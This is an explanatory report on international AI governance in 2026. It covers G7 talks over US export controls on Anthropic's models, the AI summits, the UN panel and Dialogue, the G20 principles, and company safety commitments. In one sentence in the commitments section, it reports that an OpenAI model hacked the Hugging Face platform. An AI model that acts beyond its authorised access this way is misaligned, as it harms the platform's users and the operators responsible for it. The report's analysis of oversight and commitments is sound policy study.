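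The cyber expert group's members come from finance ministries, central banks and other financial authorities, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*. Its role is therefore narrower than its name suggests. The leaders gave the task of sharing information about AI-assisted hacking to people who protect banks, and only encouraged the agencies that deal with attacks on other targets, such as hospitals and power grids, to keep talking. The paragraph refers to "recent developments" in frontier models but doesn't mention Mythos or the American directive.

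The leaders wrote that research and policymaking benefit from common standards for judging AI models' "impact on minors' safety", but they didn't adopt a standard or ask anybody to draft one. Bitter misreads the passage when he writes that the leaders unanimously agreed to common standards for assessing AI models. His quotation stops just before the words that limit the sentence to minors' safety. If the leaders had agreed on a set of tests, the passage would belong on the fourth step of the scale, with other common technical standards.

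Child safety was nevertheless the subject on which the governments were closest. Their ministers had already adopted principles in May, covering matters such as age checks and parental controls, and the leaders set a date for reviewing progress. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea also backed the call. But national laws still differ. That same week the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced a social media ban for children under 16, while Macron had promised one for children under 15, so a company that operates in both countries will have to enforce two age limits.

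The two AI tasks in the growth statement have no budget, date or required result, and the platform that Macron described to reporters appears in neither that statement nor the call on minors. The leaders were more specific on other subjects. Macron said that the text on critical minerals came with 195 projects and €64 billion in joint investment, and that the one on Ebola set aside more than €1 billion in emergency aid.

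### The dispute over access

Most of the other leaders worried more that the United States would stop its AI companies from selling abroad than that it would fail to regulate them. Before the directive, Anthropic had let selected organisations in more than 15 countries, including water, power, healthcare and communications providers, use Mythos to look for security flaws in their own systems. The directive showed that Washington could end such arrangements with allies as well as rivals overnight.

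Macron welcomed American officials' recognition of the danger of frontier models but called their response "strictly nationalist". He mainly warned that nobody would buy American AI if it could be switched off at any moment, and that the companies' value would suffer. The president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, was gentler, saying at the lunch that access was in the "mutual interest" of both sides because their financial systems were connected. Japan Today reports that she also praised American efforts to make AI companies act responsibly. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, hoped for close coordination with Washington and said that Europe also had to catch up.

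Part of the American case for control is reasonable. A model that finds flaws in software can help attackers as well as the people who run the software, and each new foreign user is another route for the capability to reach a hostile government. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* compares this to Washington's existing problem with advanced chips. Washington may lose control of the technology if it shares too freely, but cutting allies off pushes them to build or buy alternatives. These concerns are a better argument for vetting foreign users carefully than for banning all of them, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

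Trump also thought the Europeans had themselves to blame. "The problem we have is that we are leading everybody by a lot," he said in an interview quoted in Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). He added that Europe was losing its way entrepreneurially.

The allies asked for access while also spending money to reduce their need for it. Carney, who wants Canada to double its exports to countries other than the United States within ten years, said that it was "never a good idea to have one option". Macron promised more money for France's own AI industry in case cooperation broke down. The European Commission had already proposed laws to support European cloud, chip and AI companies, and plans for very large computing centres that it calls gigafactories.

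Most of this began before the directive. A deputy recalled in a question to the French government, published by the Assemblée nationale, that France had adopted a national AI strategy worth more than €1 billion in 2018. The deputy called the American controls a strategy of domination, with cybersecurity as the excuse. The directive made it much easier to argue for independence, but independence is still a long way off. Al Majalla points out that the European computing centres would probably run on chips from American companies such as Nvidia, or on chips made in Taiwan.

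Meanwhile, several European governments and the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of critical minerals and other inputs for AI. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs at Cohere, told Axios that governments were deciding to use American technology where they could get it and find their own workarounds where they couldn't.

This dependence makes shared rules harder to agree on, because a government that needs Washington's permission to use a model is badly placed to tell Washington how companies should test it. The National reported that the Europeans were expected to avoid the quarrel over Anthropic at the lunch and to lobby for trusted status instead. But when EU officials went to the United States two weeks later to plan a technology dialogue, a Commission spokesman said that the bloc's legislation was "not up for negotiation".

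### What became of the "trusted partners"

Over dinner on June 15, the first evening, representatives of several countries talked to American officials, mainly Lutnick, about giving "trusted partners" access to advanced models, an idea meant to settle the dispute. Three diplomatic sources described the talks in *G-7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. One source said the partners might be countries or companies. The White House said only that it had an open line of communication with its allies.

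Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) says Macron then led leaders and executives in talks on the idea. He told reporters he expected progress in the coming weeks.

The US government was already using the phrase "trusted partners" in a different sense. In the executive order of June 2, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes, trusted partners are those who receive a model after the government has previewed it, and the order doesn't promise to include allies.

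The American meaning prevailed at first. On June 26 Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The exemption covered the partners' foreign employees, but Anthropic said the approved deployment was to a set of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Four days later the Commerce Department lifted the controls entirely but kept the power to reimpose them, so allies regained access with no assurance that it would last.

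*US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in early July, as NATO leaders prepared to meet in Ankara, that Washington was still deciding which allies could use the models most capable of hacking, and that the matter was being argued informally. By September 10, three months after Mythos 5 launched, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing the model, according to *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (Euronews, 2026). The agency got access through negotiations with Anthropic (*EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, The New Indian Express, 2026), not through any G7 list.

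The UK AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5 before its launch, and no foreign body had a better claim to be trusted. Yet the Trump administration at some point asked American developers not to give the institute new models before release. The administration dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph story that Reuters reported in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). If the story is right, Britain lost its early access and regained it without a public announcement of either decision.

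As of early December 2026, the scheme discussed at Évian doesn't appear to exist. There is no public agreement, membership list or set of criteria for joining. Some allies have access, but only through separate decisions by American officials and companies. In November, Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan was still arguing that Australia and America's other closest intelligence allies should get priority access, according to HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*.

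### Did the meeting matter?

The day before the session, Kirton called it highly significant. He reasoned that Mythos had shocked leaders who knew little about AI, and that the executives could tell Trump that American companies needed allied countries' help to stay secure and didn't want to face eight different sets of rules, a message he might not accept from Macron. A month after the summit, Bitter thought the substance of its digital commitments more than made up for their small number. But one of his main pieces of evidence is the passage on common standards that he cuts short, and without that passage the commitments look slight.

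Shortly before the summit, the Commerce Department used a letter to take Anthropic's two newest models off the market. Governments don't usually treat their equals this way, which weakens Axios's claim that AI companies are now the equivalent of nation-states, even though the seating plan did suggest it.

The lunch may not have led to the return of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although the controls began to ease nine days later. The first organisations to benefit were American, which is odd if allied pressure was the cause. The administration also had other reasons to ease them, including a lawsuit from an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada.

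The companies also promised nothing new, as far as the public record shows. Before the summit, Lehane had expected it to produce voluntary commitments from technology companies, according to Quartz (2026). Macron mentioned none in his closing account. In November he held a remote meeting with governments and seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, where the companies signed a text on evaluations and incident reporting. The French announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

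The lunch probably mattered most because it put the idea of a standing forum for testing standards in front of all the leaders at once. Altman, Hassabis, Macron and, by OpenAI's account, Carney all spoke in favour of some such forum, and governments were still discussing versions of it in the autumn. But the lunch didn't commit the United States, whose consent the forum most needed. When France asked its G7 partners in September and October to set up a high-level group on testing and incidents, the US declined to join the other six in a joint statement, according to UA.News' *US did not support France’s initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026). A White House official called the proposal vague and worried about bureaucracy. France intends to try again in December, the last month of its presidency.

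## Why do the AI summits, the United Nations and the G20 end in general statements?

The G7 governments couldn't agree to set up a forum on testing standards. Larger groups of governments have discussed similar questions since 2023 at four AI summits, in a UN dialogue with about 170 countries and at a G20 ministerial meeting in North Carolina. These talks have produced many pages of text, but no requirements for developers to meet before releasing a model.

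The usual explanations are the number of countries involved, their different priorities, and US opposition to global bodies for AI. All three have played a part, but the number of countries seems to matter least.

### From safety to investment: the four AI summits

The AI summits began on November 1 and 2, 2023, when Rishi Sunak invited governments, companies and researchers to Bletchley Park in England. In the Bletchley Declaration, which is largely about danger, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, but accepted that each country might regulate in its own way.

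In Seoul the following May, the leaders of ten countries and the EU endorsed a declaration that put innovation and inclusiveness alongside safety. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU then signed a longer statement. They planned to work on thresholds at which a model's abilities would pose a severe risk without added safeguards, and to develop proposals before the next summit. China took part in the ministers' session but didn't sign, and doesn't appear to have explained why. Sixteen companies made their own safety commitments.

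Common thresholds for severe risk would have brought the summits close to a shared rule, because a tester can check whether a model has crossed one. Governments could have agreed, for example, that a model poses a severe risk once it can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. But the statement that about 60 countries endorsed in Paris in February 2025 contains no thresholds. Emmanuel Macron and his co-chair, Narendra Modi of India, had turned the discussion towards access, jobs, energy use and AI in the public interest.

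The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's statement. JD Vance, the US vice president, warned the summit against paralysing AI with regulation (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). The British government objected that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security. A redraft that satisfied one government might well have put off the other.

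The New Delhi summit in February 2026 drew the most signatories, and its declaration contains very few demands on developers. Nearly 90 countries and international organisations endorsed it, including the United States, Britain and China. It mainly concerns spreading the benefits of AI through access to computing power, skills and public services, and its initiatives are voluntary. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, said at the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. His government could still sign the declaration because it did not set up any such governance.

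| Summit | Who endorsed the main text | Who refused, and why | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Nobody publicly | Severe risks from the most capable models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU (leaders); 27 countries and the EU (ministers) | China, at the ministers' session; no public reason known | Safety, innovation and inclusion |
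| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, with the EU and the African Union | The US, which warned against excessive regulation; the UK, which wanted more on governance and security | Access, jobs, sustainability and investment |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and international organisations | Neither the US nor the UK this time | Access, skills and economic development |

The summits' official names changed along with their subject, from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley to the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Macron used the Paris meeting to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI. Around the New Delhi summit, the Indian conglomerates Reliance and Adani each announced plans to invest $100 billion or more. A host government has obvious reasons to prefer investment announcements to an argument about thresholds.

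More countries had also joined the summits since Bletchley. Most of these newcomers have no frontier developer to regulate, and many of their citizens have little access to AI. Some safety work continued through the expert group that governments had commissioned at Bletchley. The group, led by Yoshua Bengio, published reports before both the Paris and New Delhi summits. Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

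### The UN's scientific panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives the panel 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. Members must disclose conflicts of interest and may not work for the UN.

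The panel must produce one summary report a year that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It can therefore tell governments that tests for dangerous abilities are unreliable, but it can't tell them to require better ones. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue may deal with military AI.

The panel's members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, according to Minkara, a profile from the UN's information centre in Washington. Two are from the United States, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*, although the American government objected to the panel.

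When the General Assembly appointed the members of the AI panel in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. Its representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian expert, who it said helped manage a large state-owned bank.

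The panel published a preliminary report days before the Dialogue opened in July. It warned that policymakers may not get the evidence they need to govern AI until it's too late to act (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). The report covers deepfake harassment and cyberattacks, which are already happening, as well as job disruption, biological risks and threats to people's autonomy. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Brookings, 2026) adds that the panel found gaps in how risks are measured and reduced before release.

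Most of this overlaps with the report that Bengio leads. The panel's advantage is its standing, since its members were chosen by an Assembly vote open to every country, including the many not invited to Bletchley. But Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press that the preliminary report didn't establish the panel's independence.

### Two days in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, from CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, puts the number of countries represented at 163. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), puts it at more than 170. Organisations and individuals had sent in more than 1,500 written submissions.

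The meeting had no mandate to produce a declaration. Under the resolution, its two co-chairs, one from a developing country and one from a developed country, write a summary of what they heard. Governments don't have to negotiate the wording or sign the summary, but they also don't have to stand by it afterwards.

At a press conference in Geneva, an AFP reporter asked whether there would be a joint statement or anything else concrete. Co-chair Egriselda López of El Salvador pointed to the summary and to a voluntary online hub where governments and others can list their projects (United Nations, *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, automatic transcript). She said the summary and the panel's report would be the foundation for talks in 2027.

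In the summary, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* excerpts, the co-chairs list four "areas of emerging convergence":

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that people weigh its opportunities against its risks.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Developers and governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life.
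- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

It's hard to imagine a government objecting to any of these, or a developer having to change anything because of them. According to the United Nations page for the event, the organisers' proposed themes included "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI", but the four areas don't include testing powerful models.

The written submissions help explain the omission. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to a summary from IT-Online, a South African news site. Capacity-building means helping countries acquire the computing power, skills and institutions to use and govern AI. Companies, academics and campaigners could send in their views, but the Dialogue belongs to a body in which only governments vote.

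The governments' ranking makes sense for most of these countries. A country with no frontier developer can't do much about how OpenAI or DeepSeek tests a model, but it can ask for data centres and training. The ranking also counts each government equally, whatever its influence over the technology, so the United States and China, home to nearly all the leading developers, are only two of 193.

The Dialogue didn't settle funding even for capacity-building. Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed a global fund for AI. Asked how large it would be, Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, said she couldn't give a figure because the work was only starting. She expected governments to set up the fund before the next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

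### How consensus weakened one paragraph

The UN published successive drafts of the resolution that created the panel and the Dialogue, so readers can trace how one paragraph changed. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations. On July 17, 2025, their ambassadors, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), sent the fourth revised draft to every country's mission and placed it under a "silence procedure" until 1 p.m. the next day.

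Under a silence procedure, a text is adopted unless somebody objects before the deadline. This saves time because nobody has to speak or vote. But a government can hold up the whole text over one sentence, and the drafters then have to find wording it will accept.

The Assembly adopted a different text more than five weeks later, so at least one state presumably objected. The public record doesn't show which one. According to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, the most significant change was in paragraph 8, which covers what governments should eventually agree on, ahead of a review of the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital cooperation.

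| Version | What governments would produce | How they would produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Second revision, June 4, 2025 | A "substantive chapter" on AI governance | As part of the compact's review |
| Third revision, June 24 | A General Assembly resolution on AI governance | Consultations |
| Fourth revision, July 17 | A declaration on priority areas for AI governance | Negotiations between governments |
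| Adopted text, August 26 | "Common understandings" on those priority areas | Consultations between governments |

The wording became more ambitious, then less ambitious. The second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) provided for only a chapter in a wider review. In the June 24 draft, the drafters raised this to a separate resolution on AI, which CADE says was contentious. They replaced the resolution with a declaration in the July 17 draft, and the final text doesn't name a document.

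In that last step, governments were to hold "consultations to agree on common understandings" instead of "negotiations to elaborate a declaration". In a consultation, diplomats give their views rather than bargain over a text line by line. The governments would still have to agree on something, but a few paragraphs in the co-chairs' notes might be enough.

Companies and campaign groups also lost the chance to endorse the declaration, which a developer could have signed alongside governments. Under the adopted text, governments need only take these groups' contributions into account.

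None of the four versions would have been binding, since a General Assembly resolution on AI can only recommend. Diplomats still spent part of a summer weakening the text, and they had reason to. Stan points out that governments cite G20 language, which is equally unenforceable, as a reference point when they act at home, and the same is true of UN language. A government that opposes global rules will therefore want the first agreed sentence about them to be as weak as possible.

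The drafters may have made concessions to avoid American opposition, but the evidence is circumstantial. That same morning, the United States demanded a vote on a routine resolution about the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The United States was plainly willing to be alone, yet it let the AI resolution pass without a vote. But other countries may also have disliked the declaration. The Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, said only that the bloc had shown "considerable flexibility", which suggests that it gave something up but not to whom.

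### What the G20 agreed at Chapel Hill

The G20's ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on September 1 and 2, 2026. A White House official had said beforehand that the United States would press members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI, according to Stan, who cites Reuters. Canada had signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation and public safety. The United States had an advantage as host. When it took over the presidency in December 2025, it made lighter regulation one of its three priorities for the year, according to Martí Noticias' *Estados Unidos excluye a Sudáfrica del G20 y redefine prioridades globales*.

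By the second afternoon, the ministers had agreed on a statement and a set of "Carolina Principles" for emerging technologies. China, Russia and the EU supported the principles. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said getting everyone to agree had taken an "enormous amount of work", according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. He called the agreement a "historic moment of unity" in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026).

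The G20's *Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) lists 24 things that governments "aim to" do. Many concern research money, faster permits and trials that temporarily exempt a company from some regulations. Governments also aim to apply each sector's existing rules and to write new ones only for the gaps. For example, a medicines regulator would deal with AI that designs drugs, and a banking regulator with AI that approves loans. It's less clear who would deal with a general-purpose model that can find flaws in any industry's software.

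Business Standard and *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026), an article from the Greek outlet InfoCom, both report that the G20 principles urge members to avoid creating new regulatory bodies. The published text contains no such clause. The closest passage calls on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies", while still allowing international discussions.

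An American official can cite that sentence against a global AI agency, a European official in defence of the EU AI Act, and a Chinese official in defence of China's own controls. If the Americans did ask for an explicit promise not to build new institutions, the need for consensus weakened their text just as it had weakened the UN's. The phrase "where appropriate" occurs four times in the principles, so a government can usually avoid pursuing one of these aims by deciding that the aim isn't appropriate.

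Neither the principles nor the G20 (2026) ministers' statement includes a request for developers to test frontier models before release or report serious incidents. The ministers instead affirmed that consumers would choose the best AI models through free-market competition. Competition is a poor safeguard against models that harm people other than their customers, though it may well produce better office assistants. The ministers also encouraged all members to promote access to secure and trustworthy models. Governments worried about American export controls can now quote that line back to the US government.

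Some participants wanted more than the meeting produced. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, supported innovation but warned of a recent wave of attacks by uncontrolled models and called for close international coordination. Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis also said international standards and oversight were needed, InfoCom reports. But Jensen Huang of Nvidia advised governments to regulate actual rather than hypothetical harm. The same week, the chair of the Financial Stability Board told G20 finance ministers that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability, according to Stan.

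The agreement was unanimous only among the states present. The United States had excluded South Africa from this meeting as well as the Miami summit, so the texts open in the name of the ministers "who assembled in Chapel Hill". Under a consensus rule, only states in the room can object, which gives a host that decides who attends some control over the consensus.

As of December 5, 2026, the leaders haven't met, but they are due to adopt the principles in Miami later this month. *G20 Heads to Miami Without a Consensus*, a Rio Times article produced by an automated newsroom, reports that their foreign ministers failed to agree on any joint text in Atlanta on October 31. The United States instead issued a chair's statement, which the host writes alone and which commits no other government. Secretary of State Marco Rubio blamed the presence of countries at war with each other. That dispute wasn't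 about AI, and ministers have already agreed on the wording of the principles, so the leaders may still adopt them.

### Testing the three explanations

The number of members is not the main obstacle, because small groups have not written firmer texts on AI than large ones. Seven leaders at Évian produced general statements and requests for further discussion. The statement signed by the leaders of ten countries in Seoul was no more demanding than the one 28 countries agreed to at Bletchley. The much larger Council of Europe completed a treaty on AI, and the EU has a binding law.

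Agreement takes longer when more countries are involved. According to Stokel-Walker, Baerbock told an audience in Geneva that finding agreement among the UN's 193 members was "almost impossible". But she also told reporters that governments needn't wait for all 193, because groups of countries from different regions had moved first on climate and human rights. Sixty countries could do the same for AI without anyone's permission, but the signatories in Paris didn't.

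**Opposition by one powerful state.** American opposition explains much of what happened in 2025 and 2026, including the refusal in Paris and the line on new bodies at the G20. It can't explain why the earlier texts were also general. Under President Joe Biden, the United States signed at Bletchley and Seoul, and in March 2024 it led a General Assembly resolution on safe and trustworthy AI.

When the United States stayed out, the other governments still agreed to nothing much firmer. The Paris signatories made no binding promises, though they may have softened the text beforehand in the hope that the United States would sign. The UN General Assembly appointed the scientific panel over American objections, but the panel's mandate already barred it from recommending policy.

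The US government can make a firm text seem hardly worth the effort, because other countries can't send inspectors to a laboratory in San Francisco. Participants in the Brookings meeting agreed that American engagement would improve any forum's chances.

**Differing priorities** among governments are the explanation that fits the whole period best. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, both an American-led resolution on trustworthy AI and a Chinese-led one on capacity-building. Governments could support both because neither forced them to choose. Two years later, countries' statements in Geneva still differed on basic matters. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in human rights law, while the statements of Japan, Türkiye and the Group of 77 and China didn't mention human rights, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article on EJIL: Talk!, the European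 Journal of International Law's blog.

Its three authors found that one theme, universal access to AI, recurred across the statements, and they think the UN could get real commitments on it. The summits and the UN have moved towards access, as one would expect if governments write about what they have in common. But agreeing on access doesn't settle who pays for it, which may be why the fund still had no stated amount in July.

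The different priorities explain the vague language under both Biden and Trump. Since 2025, American opposition has made it even harder to move from such language to an institution. Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the UN's telecommunications agency, told a panel in Geneva that binding global frameworks were essentially out of reach in the current political climate, Stokel-Walker reports. A change of government in Washington might improve the climate, but the Bletchley and Seoul texts, both agreed under Biden, suggest that it wouldn't be enough.

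### The case for talking anyway

Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) calls the new UN bodies "mostly powerless" but able to set global agendas on AI. Defenders of these forums can accept that the bodies have little power. They argue that governments need common evidence before they can have common rules, and that most governments have had no part in the discussion.

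Two governments can't adopt the same test for dangerous abilities until they roughly agree on which abilities are dangerous. Participants at the Brookings meeting saw views on risk converging across forums, and they partly credited the safety report that began at Bletchley and the UN panel. A report from 40 experts of many nationalities may also persuade a government that wouldn't trust an American or Chinese laboratory's account of its own models.

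The summits are a reason not to expect too much from better evidence, which doesn't help if the people who receive it are more interested in something else. Governments received better evidence about severe risks with each edition of Bengio's report, and over the same period they moved their summits away from the subject.

I find the argument about representation stronger.

The reason is that 118 countries, mainly in the global South, were party to none of the international AI governance efforts sampled in *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by a UN advisory body. Only seven countries were party to all of them. People in those 118 countries use models built elsewhere, and their banks and hospitals face the same AI-assisted attacks as those in other countries.

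Several participants in the Brookings meeting called the Geneva Dialogue the first genuine opportunity for governments in the global South to shape the direction of AI governance. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) likewise describes it as a rare opportunity when other ways to cooperate are shrinking. Countries that attend are heard and make some useful contacts, but they gain no power over the companies. The AI for Good Global Commission, which the UN's telecommunications agency helped to launch that month, brings some of these countries' leaders together with technology executives.

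Even this opportunity may be brief. The panel's members serve until February 2029, but the General Assembly has so far provided for only one more Dialogue, in May 2027. The Assembly can extend the arrangement when it reviews the Global Digital Compact. If it doesn't, the panel will still have to produce an annual report but will no longer have the meeting where it is supposed to present it.

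## Do AI companies and governments keep their voluntary promises?

Governments have agreed on few requirements for AI developers, so they rely mainly on companies' voluntary promises. The White House obtained a set of promises in 2023, companies from several regions made others at the Seoul summit, and the White House obtained another set in September 2026. Researchers have scored the 2023 and Seoul promises, and the results suggest that companies do best on promises that are cheap to keep or good for business. But nearly all the evidence comes from what companies publish about themselves, so a low score may mean that a company broke its promise or only that it didn't report keeping it.

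### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight promises to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies said they would keep the promises until regulations on the same subjects took effect. Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody formally cancelled the companies' promises.

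Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough check in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company pays outsiders who report flaws in its systems. Two of them separately answered every question for all 16 companies, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. The two agreed on 76% of the 480 answers and settled the rest with their co-authors.

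The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The averages for each promise varied even more:

| Promise | Average score | What explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-made audio and images | 92% | Many signatories don't make such models and got full marks anyway |
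| Report publicly on models | 64% | Every company described what its models can do, which also helps to sell them |
| Research risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that their trust and safety teams had real authority |
| Share information about risks | 53% | All had joined a government-run consortium, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared private information with the government |
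| Try to make models misbehave before release ("red-teaming") | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered all the listed risks |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company met the test for helping citizens understand AI |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights from theft | 17% or 23% | Most companies published nothing that earned a point |

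Companies scored worst on the promise to protect model weights, the core parameters that a thief could copy to run the model. The paper gives two averages for this promise because it scores Palantir at zero in one place and 100% in another, but the promise ranks last with either average.

The 92% for labelling is misleading because it counts companies that make no audio or images as having kept the promise, though they had nothing to label. The eight companies whose models do make audio or images averaged 84%, still the best result for any promise. Most of the eight helped run an industry body that was already developing labelling standards.

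The six top scorers are the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier safety. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. Wang and colleagues suspect that the earliest signatories scored well because the promises suited the way they already worked. If so, the scores reflect how companies were already behaving and are little evidence of whether the promises changed anyone's behaviour.

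Only one of the eight promises was about public reporting, so a company could keep the other seven without telling the public. It may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights, for example. Still, for each of the three questions on weight security, at least one company earned the point from public documents, so some disclosure is possible.

The researchers were also lenient where the wording was vague. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms makes the sexual exploitation of children harder to detect.

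High scores need as much caution as low ones. OpenAI scored highest, but in September 2026 The New York Times reported, drawing on internal emails, that the company had ignored staff warnings about security months before one of its models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (summarised in Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). That happened after the period the study covers, so it doesn't prove the score wrong, but nobody could have learned of those warnings from OpenAI's public documents.

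### The Seoul commitments

The promises that companies made in Seoul in May 2024 are more demanding. Sixteen companies signed, and four joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would find and manage severe risks before the Paris summit in February 2025. Each also promised to set thresholds beyond which it would consider a risk intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the model's risks below them, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

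A company that kept this promise might have to give up a product it had spent heavily on. But each company sets its own thresholds, and the text reproduced in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* lets companies change their approach as the science develops, as long as they publish their reasons.

Twelve of the 20 signatories have published a framework that deals with severe risks. Sources count either six or eight that haven't, depending on how they treat IBM and Samsung. IBM summarised its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a nonprofit that tests AI models. The other six are Mistral, Inflection, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and the Chinese companies MiniMax, 01.AI and Zhipu (now called Z.ai).

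The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that campaigns for AI companies to keep their promises, graded the 16 original signatories just after the deadline. It found that ten had fallen short on at least one part of the commitment. Six got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit SaferAI assessed what the 12 published frameworks commit companies to do. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they decide who is responsible. A firm commitment scored higher than a statement that the company "may" do something.

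Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. The four areas had similar medians, from 16% for identifying risks to 21% for reducing them.

These scores are very low, partly because the benchmark is deliberately ambitious and AI companies haven't had decades to develop their practices, as airlines have. It is more useful to compare each company's framework with what others in the industry have already written. A framework that combined the best existing answer to each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so companies could promise much more without inventing anything new.

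The study assesses documents, so it can't show whether companies follow them. For example, xAI released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on its test results, although it had promised in its framework to share them. The scores also depend on judgement, and SaferAI had helped the third-placed company, G42 of the United Arab Emirates, write its framework. Stelling and colleagues disclose the connection and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether the scores were too generous.

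### When companies rewrite their promises

A company that controls its own framework can also weaken it. Between its February 2025 draft and the final version in August, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. The final version also left out the draft's specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. By then xAI had released Grok 4, whose results on hacking tests exceeded those thresholds.

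The third version of Google DeepMind's safety framework lets the company consider how much risk a model adds beyond what competitors have already released. Anthropic removed its promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell short, but explained at length why. The Seoul text allows such changes if companies give reasons, so Anthropic arguably followed the procedure even though it dropped one of its most important promises.

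The companies have a serious argument for these changes. If one careful developer stops and the others carry on, a company that takes fewer precautions may release the dangerous model a few months later anyway. But when every developer judges its risk relative to its competitors, one company that lowers its standards makes it easier for the rest to lower theirs.

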